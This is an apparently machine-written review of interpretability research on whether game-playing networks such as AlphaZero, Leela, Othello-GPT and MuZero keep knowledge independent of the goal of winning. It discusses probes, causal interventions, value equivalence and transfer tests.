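The study also bears slightly on whether AlphaZero's knowledge can be separated from its goal. If researchers had found nothing about threats, mobility or king safety in the network, it would be hard to believe that its knowledge could serve other goals. Finding these concepts removes that objection, but probes would also have found them in a network that had learned only what it needed to win.

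### The selection problem

Stockfish's programmers wrote its evaluation terms to help it tell winning positions from losing ones, so the terms assign points to facts about the board that affect the result. In the descriptions McGrath and colleagues give, knights on protected outposts and rooks on open files earn extra points, and a passed pawn earns a larger bonus as it gets closer to promotion. Bishops lose points if they stand on the same colour of square as their own side's pawns.

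The 116 additional concepts are less explicitly evaluative, but players still named ideas such as forks, pins and passed pawns because they help to win games. None of the concepts was chosen for being irrelevant to winning.

Stockfish's total score is the extreme case, because it estimates who is winning and AlphaZero's network learned to estimate the same thing. An r² above 0.75 is impressive agreement between two very different programs, but a probe could achieve much of it by using something close to the network's own value estimate. The same problem affects narrower concepts to a lesser degree. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may pick up a confounder, something that is merely correlated with the concept. A player with a safe king and active pieces tends to be winning, so a general estimate of who is ahead could help a probe predict both king safety and piece activity.

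A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the network. Under the goal-general hypothesis, it learned a broad range of facts about the board, many of which would serve other goals. Under the value-shaped hypothesis, it learned only what helped it to predict results and choose winning moves. The truth could well be a mixture, but the two extremes make the arithmetic clear. By Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of how strongly each predicted it:

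odds after = odds before × P(finding | goal-general) / P(finding | value-shaped)

The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each row starts from an even chance that the goal-general hypothesis is true.

| Concept being probed | Chance of finding it if goal-general | Chance of finding it if value-shaped | Goal-general hypothesis if found | Goal-general hypothesis if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
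| One that helps predict the winner, such as king safety | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 51% | about 33% |
| A reward-irrelevant fact | 0.80 | 0.10 | about 89% | about 18% |

Finding king safety barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses because both predicted it, whereas finding a reward-irrelevant fact would change them a great deal. The 0.80 is below 1 because even a broad learner might miss any particular irrelevant fact. The 0.10 is above 0 because such a fact could be learned by accident or because it happens to help predict the result.

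On these numbers, it would take 39 independent findings like king safety to provide as much evidence as one finding of a reward-irrelevant fact. McGrath and colleagues tested 209 concepts, but the findings aren't independent. Mobility, space and threats overlap heavily, and if training for the result explains one of them, it probably explains the others.

The figure of 0.90 may be too high, because before the study it was far from obvious that a network trained to win would hold human concepts at all. But the same doubt applies to the goal-general hypothesis, because broad knowledge can also take a form that people don't recognize. If both probabilities fall to 0.5, the finding doesn't change the odds. It would be stronger evidence if human concepts were much less likely in a network that learned only what it needed to win, but it is hard to see why they would be, since people developed these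 concepts in order to win.

### Looking for concepts without a list

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to let the network supply the concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that go beyond human play. They compared the line of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for a direction in the network's activations, v, that scored the preferred line higher at every step t:

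v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. Among the directions that meet this condition, the method selects a sparse one, with few large entries.

The researchers then kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this version on example positions for each concept and checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they removed any concept that they could reconstruct as accurately from activations on human games as from activations on AlphaZero's own games.

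Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. The sizes of these gains are unreliable because there were only four players and the puzzles differed before and after. Still, all four improved, and the study is decent evidence that AlphaZero has learned things about chess that strong players don't know, and that they can learn some of them.

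Schut and colleagues don't start from a list of human concepts, but their method is more biased towards knowledge that helps a player win. They define a concept as knowledge that someone can use to solve a task, and they find each one by comparing the moves AlphaZero prefers with those it rejects. This method is very unlikely to find a fact that has no bearing on the result. The transfer of these concepts to grandmasters doesn't show that the knowledge can serve a different goal, since the grandmasters were also trying to find the best move.

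A more neutral method is to break the network's activity into many simple parts, called features, and see what each one responds to. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. They trained replacement layers that reproduce the network's calculations with only a few features active at a time, then checked their interpretations of the features against written rules. Some features mark the squares a knight can reach, and others mark threats of checkmate. One is active across the whole board when the network rates the position as winning for the player to move.

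Lin and colleagues also found a feature that is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king. This has an obvious use in defence, because an enemy bishop can give check only from a square of that colour. So although the feature may look irrelevant to reward, a critic could trace it back to winning, and it is hard to find anything in chess for which a critic could not do the same.

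The published list includes only the features that Lin and colleagues chose to explain. A fuller count could be informative if it included features that affect neither the chosen move nor the predicted result. McGrath and colleagues also searched without preset concepts, and most of what they found in the later blocks remains unexplained.

### Facts copied from the input

Even a truly irrelevant fact would be poor evidence if the network had simply copied it from its input. AlphaZero's input says where every piece stands, so anyone who looks for a knight on f3 in the first block will find it. The same fact may still be there in the last block, because of how the network is built. Each block adds its own calculation g to what it received and removes any negative numbers:

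output = max(0, input + g(input))

Unless g cancels a piece of information, much of it passes through unchanged. McGrath and colleagues followed one activation that responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and it behaved similarly in all 20 blocks. They point out that the network needs to keep track of the pieces anyway, because it must assign its move probabilities to legal moves. They could read simple piece counts at every block and stage of training, including before the network had learned anything.

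Lin and colleagues found something similar in Leela. One feature in the first layer is active on every enemy knight and nowhere else, but nobody would take this as a sign that Leela has learned something about knights.

The comparison with the raw input guards against this mistake, but a comparison with an untrained network is also necessary. Even random calculations turn the input into many more numbers for a probe to use. McGrath and colleagues' measurements over time start before training, so they include this comparison.

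A network may copy its input through to later layers, which complicates any test that uses facts visible in the input but irrelevant to reward, such as the colour of a stone on a dead cell in Hex. If a probe can still recover the colour from a late layer, the colour may remain because removing it brought no benefit, so it would be more informative to find that it had disappeared.

AlphaZero shows a slight sign of losing information about individual pieces when it computes the value of a position. Schut and colleagues tested how well their method could detect particular pieces in different parts of the chess network. It succeeded 99% of the time in the last block that the two outputs share, and 95% of the time in a late layer of the part that computes the value. They speculate that the value calculation no longer needs to represent each piece separately because it only has to produce a single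 number. However, 95% is still very accurate.

### What the Hex agent did with dead cells

Lovering and colleagues come closest to probing for something that winning doesn't require. They studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex on a 9×9 board, at 21 points in its training. Most of their nine concepts are patterns that help a player connect stones. In a "bridge", for example, two stones have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player can connect them by filling the other. They also included dead cells and "captured" cells, which one player can make dead. Neither player should waste a move on either kind.

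For each concept they built 2,500 boards. A probe can easily tell half-random boards apart by features other than the concept, so the boards without the concept had the same mix of stones, but the stones that would form the pattern were scattered. As a control, they consistently rearranged the cells of each board. The shuffled boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones, so it measures what the network adds by processing the board as a Hex position.

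They also tested the agent's behaviour. For each connecting pattern, they built 100 positions in which the agent would win only if it responded correctly. For dead and captured cells, they let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled them.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It usually began to pass these tests before the probes improved, and the search began to pass them before the network did on its own. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them. This fits the value-shaped hypothesis well, because the network learns from moves that the search found useful for winning. But a network with more general knowledge would have learned from the same moves.

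Probes detected dead and captured cells less accurately than the other concepts, and at the end of training the agent still played pointless moves in 25% of the tests of these concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have no "qualms" about wasting a move when this doesn't change the outcome. Training doesn't penalize such moves, since a win counts the same however many moves it takes.

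The value-shaped hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it isn't a clean test. Knowing that a cell is dead can still help a player win, so the concept is only less relevant to the reward than a bridge is. Dead cells may also be harder to recognize, and the researchers did not match the concepts for difficulty. They also did not probe for the colour of a stone on a dead cell, which can't affect the result.

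Another finding shows why even very general knowledge can be ambiguous. The Hex network receives the board as a flat list of cells, with nothing to indicate which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for each cell and found that neighbouring cells came to have similar weights. Late in training, these weights were enough to recover the board's layout almost perfectly. The agent had learned the board's geometry, which would be useful for practically any goal in Hex. But a player wins at Hex by joining neighbouring cells, so an agent whose only goal was to win would have had to learn that geometry too.

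### When the network uses what it encodes

A probe may detect a fact that the network encodes but doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. The best examples in chess come from studies of look-ahead in Leela, whose network chooses strong moves even without search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles with a single best line of play. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the activations they had replaced mattered to that choice. The square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect, so the network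 was using information about a position that had not yet been reached.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The effect weakens with distance, and the seventh move seems close to the limit. Cruz also found that the network's look-ahead includes alternative lines. When two first moves were about equally good, interfering with the later squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other.

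These experiments establish much more than a probe can, but they don't help decide between the two hypotheses, because both predict that the network will use what it knows to choose moves. If anything, showing that a feature helps choose winning moves confirms that training to win would favor it. The experiments don't show whether the feature would also help an agent with a different goal.

Probably only some of the knowledge in look-ahead would be useful to a player who was trying to lose. To follow a line of play, the network needs to know how the pieces move and which squares they would attack afterwards, and such a player could use all of that. But the network also needs to anticipate good moves for both sides, where "good" means helping to win. If both players were trying to lose, they would have to consider quite different lines. Copying activations from one position to another changes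 both kinds of knowledge at once. Cruz found that one of the most important components for look-ahead matters much more in lines that end in checkmate. This may be a sign that the component is specialized for the goal, although such lines are also unusually forced.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the chess network Leela can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They passed the activations from each layer through the final part of the network to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In thousands of puzzles, the network favoured the solution at a middle layer but chose a different move in its final output. The look-ahead still influenced the output, but later layers shifted towards safer moves. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these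 puzzles.

The adjustment changed the network's style of play without changing its goal. It altered which moves the network chose and left useful calculations in place, but this does not show that the calculation in the middle of the network is knowledge and the preference for safety near the end is a separate value. Preferring safe moves is a habit that usually helps to win, and the researchers measured success by whether the network found the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network was failing at the goal it already had rather than pursuing a different one.

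Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also found a difference between early and late layers, in another chess network. Their probes recognized human concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deep ones. They interpret this as the network moving away from human ideas as it gets closer to choosing a move. A linear probe can't show whether the network discarded those ideas or combined them into something more complicated, and knowing which happened wouldn't show whether the ideas would have been useful for a different goal. A more direct approach is to change what the network learns to do, as with Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves instead of winning ones.

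## How the training objective changes what a game model represents

AlphaZero, Leela and the Hex agent were all trained to win, so studying them cannot show how much of their knowledge comes from that goal. Studies of networks trained to predict moves come closer to testing this, but in most of them the researchers changed the training games and kept the objective the same.

### Othello-GPT and its two training sets

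In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the ordered list of squares already played. The model never receives the board or the rules. AlphaZero could have copied facts about the board from its input, but Othello-GPT has to work out the colour of every disc from the moves.

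Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and the other on championship games between strong human players. They had only about 140,000 championship games and held back a fifth of them for testing. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white.

| | Untrained network | Championship version | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
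| Top prediction is an illegal move | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares misread by the best non-linear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can compute part of the board state itself. But on an untrained network it does little better than the linear probe, so most of its success must come from what Othello-GPT learned. Later researchers found that linear probes also work well if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

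Othello-GPT also uses this information. Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They call what they found a world representation, but it covers only the current board, not how moves change it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) also looked for the rules. In the synthetic version, linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move broke.

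The championship version did much worse on a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should then allow the same continuations. The synthetic version usually allowed the same continuations, but the championship version treated most such pairs of openings as different positions. When the experimenters replaced some of the championship version's moves with other legal ones, it soon began making illegal moves.

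### gwern's reading and Turner's objections

In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, one reader suggested training a network on legal moves, freezing it, and adding new layers that learn to play well, so that the finished player would have to use an accurate picture of the board. The pseudonymous writer gwern expected this to fail if training went on long enough. Gwern argued that an agent trained on reward would come to ignore facts that don't help it win, even if someone had built them in.

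gwern imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. The best agent would learn to press the button and nothing else about Othello. Chess tablebases were another example, since they play perfectly but contain no concepts of chess. gwern took the championship version of Othello-GPT as a real case of the same thing, in which the stronger player had already discarded much of its knowledge of the board.

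Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubted that practical systems ever train long enough to reach this limit. Developers stop training large language models early because going further is a poor use of computing power. Turner also pointed out that many different networks can carry out the same optimal policy, some by tracking the board and others by rules of thumb. A proof that the policy converges would not show which of these networks training produces, because that depends on the initial network and the kinds of solution training tends to find. gwern agreed that most agents outside simple games would not converge fully, and expected a large model placed in a robot to keep most of its irrelevant knowledge. A smaller model trained to copy that robot's behaviour would probably lose much more of it.

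gwern is right that perfect play doesn't require a full picture of the world, and the tablebase is a good example. But it doesn't follow that training removes whatever is unnecessary. In AlphaZero's loss, the only term that could count against useless information is the penalty on large weights. That gives training a reason to drop a costly calculation, but hardly any reason to drop information that is cheap to keep.

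Othello-GPT is also a poor example of the process gwern describes. The championship version was trained to predict strong players' moves, not to win, and it was penalized for a wrong prediction even if the move it predicted was better. The information it lacks also matters for winning, because the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal and who has won at the end. The model tries an illegal move about once in every 19 turns, which an agent that had discarded only what it didn't need to win would not do.

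Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the opposite. They altered the network's record of one square at a time and measured how much this changed its top prediction. The synthetic version relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, whereas the championship version relied on many others too. So the version that imitates strong players seems to use more of the board, as one would expect if good moves depend on more of it. But the method depends on the probes, which are less accurate for the championship version, so some of the extra squares may be noise.

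### The number of games and the kind of games

A simpler explanation for the weak championship version is that it saw too few games. The synthetic version had nearly 180 times as many. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on subsets of both collections, which allows a comparison at equal size. These are the rates of illegal moves for GPT-2, the model most similar to Othello-GPT:

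| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Full championship set (under 133,000) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| Full synthetic set (over 20 million) | – | under 0.1% |

When the seven models started with no earlier language training, all of them had a lower error rate after training on 20,000 championship games than on 20,000 synthetic ones. The full championship set also gave a lower error rate than 200,000 synthetic games. If learning from purposeful play made a network discard the rules, the models trained on championship games should have done worse than those trained on the same number of synthetic games.

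Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on. Strong players choose from a narrow range of moves, so a network can often predict a legal move by recalling what people usually play, without working out the state of the board. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the number of games matters, but it doesn't show that championship games and random games teach a network equally much about the board. Yuan and Søgaard also found that different models had similar internal features, but those models had learned from the same collection of games. Comparing a model trained on championship games with one trained on random games would have been more useful here.

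Balogh and Jelasity (2026) made a fairer comparison for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained some networks on sets of games by strong players and others on sets of random games, including one set of each kind with 500,000 games. They then had opponents play legal moves against each network until it made an illegal move or the game ended. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, and the one trained on strong play did so in 82%. When the opponent played the moves that the network rated most likely, the order reversed, with 42% for random training and 51% for strong play. Neither kind of data was clearly better, but larger sets made both kinds of network more reliable.

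Their largest set, 16 million human games from Lichess, shows how narrow data can make a network look better than it is. An opponent that looked for moves likely to provoke an error succeeded in about 38% of games when play began from openings in the training set, and in 86% when play began after 30 random moves by each side. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had not learned the abstract rules and was staying close to familiar games. But the same kind of opponent succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games, even from openings in that network's training set. These figures don't prove that the network trained on human games knows the rules better, because a network that plays well may finish its games sooner and have fewer chances to make an error. But they don't support the idea that learning from good players makes a network worse at the rules.

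Results from another domain suggest that the variety of the data matters too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and a larger network learned from 31 million routes that were shortest after small changes to the street lengths. A third learned from 91 million random walks. Each had to identify continuations that were possible from one state but not from another. The first two networks found 20% and 24% of these, so ten times as much similar data barely helped. The random-walk network found nearly all of them. When random detours replaced about half its turns, it still completed 97% of its routes legally, while the other two completed none.

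All three taxi networks had the same objective, predicting the next step. A network trained only on efficient routes learns little about the streets that efficient drivers avoid. A player trained to win could have the same gap, because it mostly encounters positions that good play leads to. Its knowledge would then fail under a new goal because it lacked experience, not because training had discarded anything. An experiment on separability has to distinguish these two causes, since more varied practice could fix a lack of experience without any change of goal.

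Balogh and Jelasity changed the objective while keeping the games the same. They trained some networks to spread their predictions evenly over all the legal options instead of predicting the move someone played. With the 16 million human games, this made the network far less reliable. The random opponent provoked an illegal move in 91% of games, up from 11%. This is surprising because an ordinary predictor treats a legal blunder much like an illegal move, so the new objective might have been expected to teach the rules better. Much of the increase may be a side effect, because many of these networks failed abruptly once a game went past 150 moves, the longest they had seen in training. The experiment shows that the objective can greatly change a network's behaviour, but not that it changed what the network knew about the board.

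They also trained some networks to report the board, which made almost no difference to how often those networks made illegal moves. In most of their networks, the activity that encoded the board seemed to have little influence on the predicted move. One type of opponent tried to confuse the probe that read the board from the network's activity. When this opponent provoked an illegal move from the network trained on 16 million human games, the move was usually illegal on the board the probe decoded too. So a network can represent the board accurately and still choose a move that is illegal on it, and finding the board with a probe doesn't guarantee that the network could use it for another goal.

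### Chess-GPT's estimate of skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had too little training data. Karvonen trained a language model, often called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello championship collections. The model reads a game as text and predicts one character at a time.

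Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger of Karvonen's two models, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. When Karvonen removed a piece from the model's internal board, 92% of its next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% when the internal board was left unchanged. A model can therefore learn an accurate picture of the board from purposeful human play. This is hard to reconcile with gwern's account of the weak Othello model, though it doesn't show what information about the board an agent trained to win would keep.

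Chess-GPT also estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model's input text did not include ratings, so it had to infer skill from the moves. Estimating skill helps it predict the next move, because a beginner and an expert often play differently in the same position.

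A player looking for the best move against a perfect opponent would have no use for this estimate of player skill. AlphaZero would have had little reason to form one either, since it trained by playing both sides with the same network. Player skill is therefore a good candidate for a feature that exists because of the training objective, like a value-shaped feature in an agent trained on reward. Confirming this would require training a second network to win, using the same records, and checking whether it also represents skill. That network might also benefit from recognizing weak opponents, so it would be best to train it on games between equally strong players.

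Karvonen also tested how changing the network's skill estimate affected its play. From the normal starting position, the network won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting. Shifting its activations towards high skill raised this only to 72.3%, while shifting them towards low skill cut it to 11.9%. The high-skill shift helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves make the game resemble one between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves to match.

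So the network had some knowledge of good moves that it wasn't using, and a simple change to its activations made that knowledge available. This is modest evidence for separability, since the network used the same knowledge to imitate both strong and weak players. But Chess-GPT was trained on games by players of many levels and had learned to switch between them, so the result isn't evidence that it could use its knowledge for a purpose absent from its training, such as losing as quickly as possible.

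None of these move predictors learned from reward. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) comes closer to testing gwern's claim. It uses reinforcement learning to train language models on the same board to name either a legal move or the best one. An exhaustive search supplies the best moves, so imitation of human players doesn't complicate the comparison. But the models receive the board as input, so a probe would again have to distinguish what they computed from what they copied.

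### Value equivalence

gwern's argument relied on value equivalence, a theory of how accurate a model has to be if an agent will use it only to estimate values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it using the Bellman update, a standard step in computing how good a policy is. Take a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number. The update replaces the number for state s with

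T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

Here a is the action the policy chooses, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is taken over any randomness in the policy and the environment. Repeating the update brings v ever closer to the true value of following π.

A model's updates depend on its own predictions of the reward r and next state s′. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update for every policy in Π and every function in V. They can disagree about almost anything else. Value equivalence compares whole models, unlike state abstraction, which merges states that an agent can safely treat alike.

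For example, suppose a robot is in a room with a charger and a lamp. The robot is either at the charger or away from it, and the lamp is either red or green, so there are four states. The robot can stay, move to the other place, or press a switch that changes the lamp's colour. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins at the charger, and γ is 0.9. The lamp never affects the reward. The best plan is to go to the charger and stay there, which is worth 10 if the robot starts at the charger and 9 if it starts elsewhere.

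Suppose the robot learns a model that predicts everything correctly except the lamp, which it predicts will never change. The table gives the updates when the robot is at the charger, the lamp is red, and the policy is to press the switch.

| Function v | Update in the real room | Update in the frozen-lamp model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best charging plan | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
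| 1 if the lamp is red, 0 if green | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

The false model is as good as the true one for the first function, and a robot using it would charge itself perfectly. The second function reveals the error. If someone then gave the robot the goal of turning the lamp green, it would find no way to do it, because in its model the switch does nothing.

The example also shows why the set of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added. Suppose the rewards are known. For each of the 12 combinations of a state and an action, a model gives the probabilities of four possible next states. These must add up to 1, so only three are free, which makes 36 free numbers in all. Let Π contain one policy for each of the three actions, which always takes that action. Requiring correct updates for a function that is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere determines where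 the robot will be after each action. This leaves 12 free numbers, which are the probabilities that the lamp will be red next. Adding the lamp function determines those too, leaving only the true model.

Training a robot on a hundred goals about where to stand would put no more pressure on it to learn about the lamp than training it on one, because none of those goals depends on the lamp.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the number of free dimensions left is at most

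|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

The product m · k means that each new function removes more freedom when there are more policies to test it with. With enough of both, only a perfect model qualifies. (The lamp room reaches that point faster than the formula requires, because nothing in it is random.)

*Proper Value Equivalence*, a later paper (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), considers a looser requirement, that the model give the correct long-run value for every policy in Π. Even when Π contains every possible policy, several different models can meet this requirement, and planning with any of them still leads to the best behaviour in the real environment. The paper also proves a general form of the lamp example. If the state has a relevant part x and a superfluous part y, and no policy in Π has a value that depends on y, a model can meet the requirement with any behaviour for y.

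The condition about policies is easy to overlook. The lamp doesn't affect the robot's reward, but it would affect the value of a policy such as "leave the charger whenever the lamp is green". The model has to predict the lamp to evaluate that policy correctly. So a fact that is irrelevant to the reward can still matter to an agent if its behaviour depends on that fact, or if it has to evaluate such behaviour in others.

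A model may misrepresent even the relevant part of the world. Grimm and colleagues trained models of a small grid of rooms in which an agent can move only horizontally or vertically. One model that met the looser requirement predicted many diagonal moves, but its errors canceled out, so it assigned every policy the right value. Such a model would be unreliable for an agent with a new goal, because errors that cancel under one reward may not cancel under another.

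Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for a given purpose, but it doesn't predict which one an agent will learn. The true model always qualifies, and so do false models that give the same values. A robot that understood the lamp and a robot that thought the lamp was frozen would charge themselves equally well, and a loss based only on values would be the same for both. Value equivalence therefore supports the claim that training on reward *allows* an agent to lose reward-irrelevant facts, which is weaker than gwern's claim. Whether the agent does lose them depends on its capacity and on how it learns, as Turner argued.

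### MuZero's model with unfamiliar policies

MuZero is the natural system to test because it learns its own model. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a measure of how far its model is from value equivalence. But this guarantee covers only the policy MuZero is currently following. Because Π contains only that policy, the theory allows many different models.

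In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's model handles other policies in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. In each environment, they compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the reward those actions would actually earn.

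MuZero's learned model was very accurate a step or two ahead, but its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, even when it evaluated MuZero's own policy. The errors were also larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. When He and colleagues saved the model at several points in training, each saved model was best at evaluating the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that MuZero learned later.

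They then tested planning without the learned policy to guide the search. Search with the learned model had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. So the learned policy both speeds up the search and keeps it to the parts of the model that are accurate.

This makes it hard to give MuZero a new goal and keep its model. A new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model's predictions are poor for those actions. These tests kept the original reward, so the predictions would probably be worse with a new one. The model also has no output for a different reward, so someone would have to train one to read it from the hidden state.

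The training objective may not be the only cause, though. Any model that learns mainly from one policy's experience is likely to be worse at predicting what happens under another, even if it learns to predict every detail of the next observation. He and colleagues suggest comparing MuZero's loss with losses that train a model to reconstruct observations, which would help show how much of the problem comes from the objective. They also did not test board games, where MuZero's model may be more robust.

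### Boards decoded from MuZero's hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go and on Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. They trained a decoder alongside it to turn hidden states back into pictures of the board. The decoded stones were accurate for positions like those MuZero had recently encountered. They were still mostly right when the model predicted a few moves ahead, but were blurry after 20. The decoder did worse on three Atari games, where it often left out small moving objects such as the ball.

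It would be easy to take this as proof that MuZero learns the board in order to win. But Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the player together, using the combined loss

L = L_MuZero + λ · L_decoder

The second term is the difference between the decoded board and the real one, weighted by λ. This term trained the hidden states to encode the board, whether or not MuZero needed it to play. The study therefore can't show what MuZero would have stored if it had trained only on results and moves.

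There is no sign that storing the board made MuZero weaker. The players with decoders were rated 89 points higher than those without in Go and 49 points higher in Gomoku, though these gains may well be noise, since Go ratings varied by more than 200 points between versions with different settings. Millidge argued that keeping unneeded information is a heavy burden on an agent, but here the burden seems to have been small. However, a 9×9 board holds very little information compared with a kitchen or a city, and most of it is useful to the player anyway.

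Guei and colleagues also ran the Gomoku model past the end of the game, as its search sometimes does by mistake. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted result stayed accurate for about ten more moves. Perhaps the model preserves the result more reliably than the stones, even when it is trained to preserve both. But the result is also much easier to preserve, because it is a single number that no longer changes.

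A cleaner experiment would train MuZero without a decoder, freeze it, and then train a decoder on its hidden states. Go would be a good choice because the arrangement of doomed stones rarely affects the result. The network could simply copy those stones from its input into its hidden state, so the decoder should also read states that the model has predicted several moves ahead. If the decoder recovered stones whose fate was undecided but not doomed ones, even when both had been on the board equally long, that would be good evidence that training for the result had shaped what the model kept.

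## Giving a trained game model a new task on the same board

Identifying doomed stones from MuZero's hidden states would show what information its model keeps, but not whether an agent could use that information for anything except winning. To test that, researchers have to give a trained network a new task and see whether its earlier training helps.

Giving a trained network a new task is a stronger test than probing it. A probe can find an accurate representation of the board inside a network that still chooses illegal moves, as Balogh and Jelasity found. In a transfer test, the network must produce the answers itself, so stored information that it can't use doesn't improve its score. If it learns the new task faster or better than an untrained network of the same design, something it learned from the old task is useful for the new one.

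As with probes, though, the choice of task matters a great deal, because a new task that relies on the same facts as the old one can't reveal broader knowledge.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general procedure called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow many. If a network has organized its knowledge around the Othello board, it should generalize by board position. After learning that one position has the label 1, it should give that label to every sequence of moves that leads to the position.

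The researchers began with networks trained, like Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They took a set of openings, worked out the board each one leads to, and randomly labelled each distinct board 0 or 1. The openings used the same moves in different orders, so a network could not predict the labels just from which squares had been played. The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 100 labelled examples and recorded the labels it gave to other openings. They did this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

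With random labels, there is no right answer for a board that was missing from the examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare pairs of openings instead of measuring accuracy. Let φ(x) be the board that the move sequence x leads to, and m(x) the label the fine-tuned network gives it. The two scores are

same-board score = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

different-board score = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

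averaged over pairs of openings and over the 100 fine-tuned networks, then rescaled so that 1 is perfect. Neither score means much alone. A network that gave every opening the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second, while one that labelled openings at random would do the reverse.

### What the Othello networks did with the board

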